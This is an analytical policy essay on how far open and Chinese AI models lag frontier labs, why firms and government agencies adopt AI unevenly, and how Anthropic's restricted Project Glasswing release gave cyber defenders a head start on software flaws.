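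At the start of each era, one lab jumped ahead with a new kind of model, and the others then worked out how. In the first era, Llama 2, the first open model near the frontier, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI had opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the second era, DeepSeek-R1 started only 12 points behind o1, and an updated R1 matched it eight and a half months after o1's preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that each era's catch-up took half as long as the last.

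Three eras are few, and the analysts drew the boundaries afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the time fell by less than a third between the second era and the third. The leaders also sped up. Their average time between releases was 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third, which gives a different picture of the trend:

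| Era | Time for open models to catch the era's first leader | Average time between leaders' releases | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Counted in release cycles, followers took slightly longer to catch up in the latest era than in the first.

The benchmarks may also make the followers look better than they are. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. The difference arises partly because developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests in October 2026, more of them private, the best Chinese model dropped from fourth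 place to twelfth by the following month's ranking.

### Diminishing returns

The arguments so far explain why followers stay close behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will eventually draw level, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially and theirs does not grow at all. They start from the finding that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls ever more slowly as compute C increases. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove,

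loss = A × C^(−α), so gap = A × C_follower^(−α) − A × C_leader^(−α)

where A and α are constants and α is between 0 and 1. C is effective compute, which counts better chips and algorithms as well as spending, so it grows for the follower too. Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows. The gap between them may widen at first, but it then closes for good.

Three of the same researchers later limited this conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap closes on every measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100, but never closes on most measures without one. The gap disappears only on measures that grow more slowly than log(log C). They place METR's time horizon among the measures on which the leader stays ahead.

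They give the example of two software engineers who work with AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants the model to make fewer mistakes between checks. No model can be more than 100% accurate, so a cheap model eventually serves this engineer as well as the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest tasks possible, so the best model is always worth more to that engineer.

Two models can be nearly equal on one measure and far apart on another. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. If so, a follower trained with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors. When the leader fails on 10% of questions, the follower fails on 14%, and when the leader fails on 1%, the follower fails on 1.4%, a difference few users would notice. But if a job has 100 steps, each with those lower error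 rates, and one mistake ruins it, the leader completes it 37% of the time and the follower 24%.

The case for convergence is strong for work with a natural standard of "good enough", such as translating files or reading handwritten forms, but weak for contests. Pilz and colleagues point out that in share trading or litigation the value comes from beating an opponent, so a small advantage can bring a large reward however good both sides are.

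### A tenth of the compute

The strongest objection to this view is that the leading labs spend far more on compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A follower may well reproduce what the leader did last year, but the leader is spending ten times as much on what comes next. Ho therefore asks whether each route helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both gain equally.

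Original research probably doesn't pass this test. Scarce compute does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that save it. A risky training run that fails also costs less if it is small. But labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with more of it can try more ideas. Rich labs also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The modern language model, the laws that relate compute to performance, and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI and Google.

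Some inventions also work best at a scale that poorer labs can't afford. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, with a 10-fold to 50-fold saving in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that, in experiments on small models, one group of innovations gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times at every size tested. Another group, which needs large amounts of compute to work well, made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as size increased. Any lab that reads about the first group can benefit from it, but a lab that can afford only small experiments might discard ideas like those in the second.

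Copying the leader's methods is more useful, but it takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during those months. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so imitation has not removed their need for research. Leaders copy too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, and researchers move between poor and rich labs in both directions.

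Distillation is the route that clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Estimates of the compute it saves vary widely. Distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH, but a developer who wants a broadly capable model saves less. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though other improvements account for some of that. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If it saves a factor of three to five, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can train as though it had a third to a half.

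That saving may shrink as training methods change. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Lambert thinks this makes distillation less relevant, since followers have to build the practice tasks and pay for the attempts themselves. But according to Anthropic, the Chinese labs also used Claude to produce such tasks and grade answers, so a strong model can help with this kind of training too. Closed labs can also train on their own customers' behaviour, which is harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names training directly on users' feedback as the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate.

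Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though another breakthrough like reasoning could change that. Lambert, one of the best-known advocates of open models, also sees a steady gap and thinks it will most likely continue. He had expected it to widen because of the difference in resources.

The wait formula predicts a steady lag when the ratio of budgets stays the same, so a steady lag does not show that compute has stopped mattering. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the lag at 93 days in early December 2026, which is shorter than the formula's seven to 22 months. Distillation and the followers' own growing budgets explain some of the difference, and favourable benchmarks may explain more. The measured lag also leaves out the time between the end of the leader's training and the model's release, which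 was 218 days for GPT-4.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain how capability can spread widely while the leader stays ahead. They define "compute efficiency" as the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training. When efficiency improves, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Every developer, including the one with the largest budget, also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

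Suppose the leading AI developer spends $1 billion on each model, a company spends $100 million and a university group spends $1 million. Suppose also that only the leader can afford some new capability at first, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls tenfold every two years, as it did for GPT-3.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can afford to train it | What the leader's $1 billion would have cost in year 0 |
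|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Leader | $1 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | Leader, company | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | Leader, company | $100 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | Leader, company, university group | $1 trillion |

After six years everybody has the original capability, but the leader's budget still buys ten times as much as the company's. That advantage matters only if there is something useful left to gain. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget doesn't help there. The leader keeps finding new capabilities first in areas where useful improvement is still possible.

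The example also holds budgets constant, which makes followers look closer to catching up than they are. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the leader's spending grows faster than everyone else's, the performance gap widens even as old capabilities become cheap. Ho thinks this could happen over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale while export controls limit Chinese labs' access to chips. Smuggling, rented computers abroad and better Chinese chips would all counteract this widening.

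### What the view predicts if leaders withhold their best models

Each route depends to a different degree on what the leader makes public. Followers can distil only the version of a model that the leader sells. 祁 argues that American companies are already trying to limit this kind of spread, which would force Chinese labs to rely more on their own compute, data and methods. Rediscovery requires only the knowledge that something is possible, and companies often reveal this, as OpenAI did with its mathematics Olympiad model in 2025. Even if the leader made nothing public, staff would still change jobs and chips would still get cheaper.

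The view therefore predicts that the lag should increase once and then level off. The wait formula gives a rough estimate of the increase. If distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute behave like a threefold one, losing distillation would about double the wait, and if it makes the gap behave like a twofold one, the wait would more than triple. A lag of three to four months would then grow to between six months and a little over a year. On the compounding view the lag would keep growing, so a few years of withholding would help show which view is right.

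Public benchmarks could easily understate the gap, because they compare followers only with the models that leaders have released. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, open models would appear to catch up while the real gap grew.

Withholding models would also preserve a gap only if nearly all the leading developers did it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't differ tenfold in compute, so the main objection to the view hardly applies among them. If one of them kept its best model internal and another kept selling one nearly as good, followers could distil from the model on sale.

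tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate the capability that Chinese labs produce from their own chips, talent and data from the part they derive from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in their research. A follower that depended mostly on the second part would slow down along with the leader, whereas one that depended mostly on the first would catch up. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a great deal and is comparatively easy to stop.

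All these predictions assume that the leader and the follower become more efficient at using compute at about the same rate. A leader that used its internal models to find improvements nobody else could reproduce would pull away even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. In April 2026 Ho thought such gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected them to become much larger within a few years.

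## The view that use, not access, separates institutions

The arguments about compounding and copying concern who can get a model of a given strength. Other researchers think that institutions differ mainly in how they use one. Two ministries could buy the same subscription on the same day and still differ widely in capability a year later, if one rebuilt its casework around the model and the other used it only to edit emails.

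### The argument from industrial history

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that scholars of great powers should have asked how quickly each country spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. Electricity is the standard example, because nearly every industry has a use for it. Scholars have mostly looked instead for the country that first dominated new industries, such as textiles or chemicals. Ding thinks the speed of this spread depends mainly on education and training, which give ordinary firms enough engineers who can apply the technology.

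Japan is his test case. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. In the first half of the 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. Japan should have kept gaining if dominating new industries decided which country pulled ahead, but it fell back as American productivity boomed in the 1990s. American firms of all kinds took up computers faster than Japanese firms, helped by a broad supply of people with computing degrees. In Japan, computers did too little to change services such as retail and banking, which make up much of a modern economy.

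Reviewers questioned this account in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays with a reply from Ding. David Kang thinks Japan was always too small to catch up, and blames a refusal to reform for its later stagnation, when growth averaged less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding's answer on size is convincing, since a country with 71% of American output was a serious rival. Kang's point about reform is harder to dismiss, because a country that generally avoids reform will probably also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers. Ding's book also compares many countries statistically, so his thesis doesn't depend on Japan alone.

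The thesis leads to advice about AI that conflicts with the compounding view. Ding thinks that the United States is better placed than China because American computer scientists work throughout the economy, and that US officials worry too much about cutting-edge inventions leaking out.

Daniel Drezner objects that general-purpose technologies often take a generation to spread, which is too long for any politician to plan for. The long delay also affects the value of early access. Getting the best model four months before a rival makes little difference to an institution that needs ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but four months is a third of the time for an institution that needs only one year.

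### Leading and trailing firms

Economists have found large and growing differences in productivity between companies that could, in principle, use the same technology. In an OECD study of why productivity growth had slowed since the late 1990s, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) found that the best firms had kept improving while the rest made little progress. Leading manufacturers raised their output per hour by 2.8% a year.

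Their longer study, the OECD's *The best versus the rest*, covers 24 countries and defines leading firms as the most productive 5% in their industry each year. Andrews and colleagues found that trailing firms grew more slowly than the leaders, although growth theory predicts they should grow faster because they have more existing methods to copy. Investment in equipment did not explain the widening gap, and in services the leaders' growing power to charge high prices explained less than a third of it.

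That left two main explanations. Digital technology may have let the best firms pull ahead by serving a worldwide market, or trailing firms may have become slower to adopt existing technology. If the leaders' success alone explained the gap, the industries with the widest gaps should have grown fastest overall. They grew more slowly, which suggests that adoption had stalled. One likely reason is that new methods depend increasingly on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and can't easily write down.

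The study also cites evidence that new technologies now reach other countries sooner but take longer to reach all the firms within a country. Open-weight models may be an extreme case, since they reach every country on the day of their release. The productivity gap grew most in industries that governments had done least to open to competition. A rough calculation suggests that the gap could have grown up to 50% less if governments had opened retail and professional services to competition faster. If trailing firms adopt new technology because of competition, government offices, which have no competitors, should adopt it even more slowly.

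### How unevenly firms use AI

According to the OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the small-business association ICSB, reports that use rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones. The difference grew by 11 percentage points, although the ratio between the two rates fell from 4.3 to 3.0. Small firms in 2025 were still far below the rate that large firms had reached in 2023, so they were more than two years behind. Open-weight models were only months behind closed ones, so few of these firms were waiting for a good enough model.

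American surveys give different rates of AI use depending on what they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. These figures count a firm or worker that uses AI a little the same as one that uses it for nearly everything.

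OpenAI's customer records are a closer test of the view, because all the firms in them can use the same models. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by how many tokens the models produce per active user. In January 2026, firms in the top tenth got 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle, and by June they got 8.3 times as many. The June ratio was 11.7 in information and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing, where it was smallest. In the leading firms, 19% of weekly users worked with saved instructions that an agent can reuse, compared with 3% in typical firms. An earlier edition, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, found that the number of messages explained only 36% of the difference between leading and typical firms. Most of the rest came from longer and more complex work.

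OpenAI sells tokens, so it has an interest in presenting heavy use as success. It also selects the leading firms by the same measure it then compares, which guarantees some gap, and the top tenth may be different firms each month. An agent that works for an hour produces far more text than a chat, whether or not the result is good. The leading firms were therefore probably not doing 8.3 times as much useful work per person. But unequal access can't explain why the ratio tripled in five months among customers with the same models.

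The firms that use AI most also tend to have other advantages. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) links OpenAI's records to company accounts and finds that American listed companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise if they were large and valuable and spent heavily on research. Bick and colleagues also traced part of the large gap in AI adoption between the United States and Europe to management practices, according to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations.

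### Why governments adopt slowly

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI and will probably fall further. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for civilian agencies. This evidence is indirect, since job advertisements and contracts don't measure how much work an agency gets done with AI.

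Vaintrob's explanation is mostly about features of government that are older than AI. Agencies lack technical staff and run old computer systems that don't exchange data. Many of their records are sensitive, and some are still on paper. An official who tries something new takes the blame if it fails and gains little if it saves money. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, uses official records and interviews with technologists from eight agencies to show how some of these obstacles work.

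Budgeting is one obstacle for government agencies. They begin planning a year's budget 18 months before that year starts, so they have to guess what they will need about two model generations ahead. Security approval is also slow. A cloud service needs a large one-time authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. The agency must then authorise its own system, and a major change usually means another assessment. These rules suit software that changes rarely, but developers replace AI models every couple of months. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may wait another six to nine months for permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

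The government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of the listings mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8% in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its report in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. The Trump administration also cut the federal workforce in early 2025, and recent hires were the easiest to dismiss because they were still on probation. It is unclear how many AI specialists left.

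Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them adopt the next system, while competition pushes other companies to follow. Even if the delay stays constant, its effect can be large. At the rate of progress Mozilla estimated, a company with the newest model can hand over tasks about ten times as long as an agency using a model 18 months old can. An agency can shorten its delay by buying a service that updates automatically, but only if its security approval covers the updates.

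### A plan for success and a plan for failure

Vaintrob's proposal has two parts. The first is to help the government adopt AI safely. Since nobody controls the speed of adoption, Vaintrob looks for measures that make it faster and safer, starting with better pay and quicker hiring for technical staff. Once one agency has vetted a product, others should be able to use it without vetting it again. Safeguards should be few, easy to follow and automatic where possible, because agencies drop burdensome rules in a crisis. Vaintrob would also keep people ready to take over if an important system failed, and prioritize agencies such as those that set technical standards, defend civilian networks and enforce export controls.

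The second part prepares for the first part failing. The government might become too weak to deal with AI at all. Independent auditors and institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands would then have to do some of its work, and safety researchers would have to deal directly with AI companies. Or a crisis might push agencies to adopt advanced AI in a hurry. Vaintrob suggests preparing for that case with standby teams of experts the government could borrow at short notice, and with tested procedures and tools it could deploy quickly.

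### Signs that government is catching up

Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies, have to list their uses of AI each year. According to Brookings, 21 agencies listed 710 uses in 2023, and 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 in 2025. Part of the increase comes from clearer instructions about what to report. The lists are also inconsistent, and some agencies included ordinary statistical programming languages. Of the projects whose stage was given, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage.

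The growth is also uneven, so treating the government as one slow adopter hides a widening gap between agencies. Large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each in 2025, up from 114 a year earlier, while small agencies went from four to five. Some difference is natural because small agencies have less work to automate, but the large-agency average rose from about 28 times the small-agency average to about 42 times in one year.

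Surveys of employees give a more favourable picture. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports results from the polling company Gallup for the last quarter of 2025:

| Share of employees | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

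The share of public-sector employees who used AI at all rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 28% in mid-2024. This is good evidence against the claim that government workers hardly use AI, and it weakens Vaintrob's 2025 evidence about individual use. But public employees are more likely to have desk jobs, where AI is most useful, so the government would probably still trail the private sector if Gallup compared similar jobs. In finance, for example, 40% of employees use AI frequently.

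Gallup's questions also measure how often people use AI, not how much work they give it. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email every morning and someone who runs agents all day both count as frequent users. Federal offices may well have caught up in their use of chatbots while falling behind in delegating work to AI. Managers seem to make a considerable difference. In public organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees with supportive managers use it frequently, compared with 37% of those without, although teams that are keen on AI may also attract supportive managers.

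### Firms that decline a better model

Slow adoption can be a sensible choice. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that keeps its old AI system when a better one is available. Choi assumes that a firm gets the most from a capable system by giving it more data and more authority to act. If the firm's safeguards can't limit what the system can reach, an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage.

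The firm decides how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit from AI is

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

where θ is the system's capability, μ is the firm's readiness to use AI, and λ measures how much damage a break-in would do given the firm's safeguards. The first two terms are the gain in productivity minus the cost of reorganising work. The fraction in square brackets is the chance of a break-in, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending, and λαθ is the resulting damage.

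When λθ is greater than 1, extra security is worth paying for, and the most profitable level of deployment is

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

When λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on extra security and α* is μ + θ(1 − λ). Profit is α*²/2 in both cases. A more capable system raises productivity through θ, but it also raises the cost of security and damage. If λ is above 1, the cost grows faster than the benefit until θ reaches λ, so each improvement up to that point leads the firm to deploy less of the system and earn less from it.

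Choi illustrates this with a choice between an old system with θ = 0.5 and a new one with θ = 2, and sets λ from the average cost of a data breach in each industry.

| Industry | λ | Profit with old system | Profit with new system | Upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

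The bank only narrowly refuses the upgrade, and in the same equations it would accept a system with θ of about 2.2. The hospital would refuse anything below 4.5, nine times the capability of its old system. Training more staff wouldn't change either decision, because μ raises deployment of the old and new systems equally. Better safeguards would change them, and when λ is below 1 the firm gains from every upgrade.

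These numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates of what real banks or hospitals do. The result holds only if a firm must give a more capable system more authority. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, which fits this assumption but doesn't prove it. Competition might still force a firm to upgrade if its rivals did. A tax office has no competitors and could keep an old system for longer.

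Refusing an upgrade may also benefit the public more than the firm. A break-in at a bank harms its customers and other banks, and the bank ignores part of that harm when it decides whether to upgrade. In Choi's example, if the harm to outsiders equals the harm to the bank, a regulator who could control only deployment would cut it from 1.84 to 0.26. Low use of AI is therefore not always a failure that policy should correct.

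### Dependence on vendors

In Choi's model, a firm with weak safeguards holds back from using AI, but federal agencies have often gone ahead. Brookings found that more than 85% of the "high-impact" AI systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk management. Agencies rely on these systems as the main basis for a decision. The safeguards may exist even where the information is missing, but outsiders can't tell. Badly run automation has done serious harm elsewhere, including in the Netherlands, where the resulting scandal helped bring down the government.

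Adoption can also make an agency more dependent on its suppliers. Where agencies reported who built a system, contractors helped build 72% of those in full use, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. The difference may mean that agencies are learning to build more themselves, or that they can make prototypes but not finish them. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute involving surveillance and autonomous weapons. An office that has rebuilt its work around one company's model has the most to lose if its relationship with that company breaks down, so successful adoption can make secure access more important.

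Vaintrob accepts these dangers and adds that whoever controls a government's AI systems could influence its decisions, and that reliance on AI companies could weaken regulators' oversight of them. But Vaintrob argues that delay makes the problem worse, because an agency that waits until a crisis will have less time for testing, less expertise of its own and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from. This argument is persuasive if pressure to automate will come sooner or later, as Vaintrob expects. It is weaker for systems that an agency could do without, such as automated fraud scoring for benefits.

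### Whether agents could do the work of absorption

Ding's history and the OECD's data come from technologies that people had to install and learn to use. AI might be different, because a capable agent can do some of this work itself. In their review of Ding's book, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI's ability to replicate itself could become the main driver of its spread. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that engineers at Virgin Atlantic use an agent to restructure old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. If agents can also clean up records, connect old databases and draft security documents, an institution with few engineers could catch up quickly. Its progress would then depend more on the quality of its model than on its staff, and access would again determine which institutions were ahead.

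Agents might even supply some of the know-how that trailing firms lack. Leading and trailing firms use the same model, which can suggest good practice to both. That help would remove one of the obstacles that Andrews and colleagues thought had slowed adoption.

So far, the gap between leading and typical firms has instead widened, tripling in the first half of 2026 as agents spread rapidly among OpenAI's customers. But the period is short, and followers often need time to copy what leaders do. Firms that were already well organised may simply have adopted agents first, as they did with earlier technologies.

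Removing many of the obstacles in government also takes official authority rather than technical work. An agent can write an application for security approval in an afternoon, but an official still has to accept the risk and sign it. The agent can't shorten a budget cycle that Congress has set or give itself the right to read tax records. Better agents therefore wouldn't speed up the slowest steps at many public bodies. A new company with no old systems and few internal rules would face almost none of these delays.

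Agents would make early access most valuable to institutions that can immediately put a new model to work, and AI developers are among the best placed to do so. According to OpenAI, 95% of its own employees use plugins every week, compared with 21% at its leading customers and 9% at typical ones. Plugins connect agents to company data and tools. OpenAI's staff also get its models before any customer does, so they have an advantage in both access and use.

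## The view that a temporary gap can protect the public

Some researchers want developers to create a temporary capability gap on purpose. Their argument applies to capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, and cybersecurity is the main example. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair its own code, but it can also help a criminal break in. If defenders get the model some months earlier, they can repair many of the flaws before criminals can find them.

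### Grades of access

Differential access takes its name from the gap between attackers and defenders, which Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, want society to make as large as possible. They introduced the term in a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. The report sets out three grades of access, which become stricter as a model's hacking abilities increase:

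| Grade | Suitable for | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Abilities that open-weight models already have | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Criminals get it too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Vetting is slow and complicated |
| Deny by default | Abilities that would let a small gang attack like a state | A few selected defenders | Everyone else is unprepared if the model leaks or a rival builds one |

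Developers would choose defenders based on how securely each can use the model and how much of society depends on that defender. A company that makes an operating system would get nearly unrestricted access, a small security firm would get partial access, and the general public would get a version with safeguards. Even under the strictest grade of access, some of the benefit should reach others. For example, a trusted operator could use the model to test other organisations' defences without sharing it.

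The report also proposed a small coalition of AI developers and "keystone defenders", such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, to repair the software that everyone else relies on. Anthropic set up a very similar coalition 11 months later.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the company's reasons. Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and it had no safeguards strong enough for a public release.

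It therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

A few dozen organisations can protect many others because so many use the same software. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a school without access to Mythos receives the repair in its next update. But the plan works only if the head start is long enough, the chosen defenders use it, and the repairs protect organisations that Anthropic did not choose.

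### How long the head start lasts

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. That lag, counted from the April launch, ended in early December 2026, while Anthropic's range extends to June 2027. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* is less optimistic about China, reporting that most assessments find it either has such models already or will have them in slightly less than a year.

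The head start could also end early if someone gets around the safeguards on a public version. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon warned the White House of a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards three days after the model's release.

Six months is enough time to deal with a single flaw, because the whole process takes about two months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) puts the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. By convention, whoever finds a flaw then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair.

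Most flaws, however, spend much longer in a queue. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that over six months the company's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. People had reviewed about 6,000 of them, or 1,000 a month. By 2 November the models had found 37,966, so reviewing the rest at that pace would take more than two years.

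Anthropic gives priority to the most serious flaws. In May, Mythos Preview rated 27% of its findings as serious. If that share still holds, the total includes about 10,000 serious flaws, and reviewers could check that many in ten months. The head start may therefore be just long enough to review the worst flaws, but it leaves little time to fix them and install the fixes.

### Whether defenders use it

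Large companies seem to have used their early access well. By late May, according to Anthropic, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual. But Anthropic chose these examples, and it did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed.

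Results are much weaker in open-source projects, which outsiders can check more easily. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, since most maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before publication. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while another 4,866 were with maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November but only 15 fixes.

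The true number of fixes is higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these figures, points out that Anthropic (2026) counts 629 repaired flaws on its dashboard because it includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. Neither count includes partners' repairs to their own products. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Since more than 60% of the ledger's entries were under two months old, many maintainers had not had their full 90 days. But even on Anthropic's figures, only 12% of the 5,087 flaws it had reported had been repaired seven months after the launch.

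Some reports also waste maintainers' time. To shorten its queue, Anthropic sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who agree to receive them, and who then have to check the reports themselves. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of findings are valid, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms have reviewed, about a sixth of the total.

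VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, so this evidence doesn't favour either side. The ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates are a bigger problem for Anthropic. VulnCheck attributes them to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, Mythos had a smaller lead than the restriction implied.

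The best clue to what slows repairs comes from Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos that was on general sale. Business customers used it to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's main explanation is that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This fits the view that staff and authority matter more than access. The launch budget therefore seems lopsided, with up to $100 million for using the model and $4 million for the people who would have to deal with its findings. The credits can also pay for repairs, since Mythos writes them, but somebody still has to test each one because a faulty update can cause wide disruption, as CrowdStrike's did at airports around the world in 2024.

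### Organisations without the stronger tools

Many hospitals, water utilities and ports have valuable data or essential equipment but spend little on security. *Beyond Glasswing* calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could remove this protection by doing work that used to require skilled people, allowing far more attacks.

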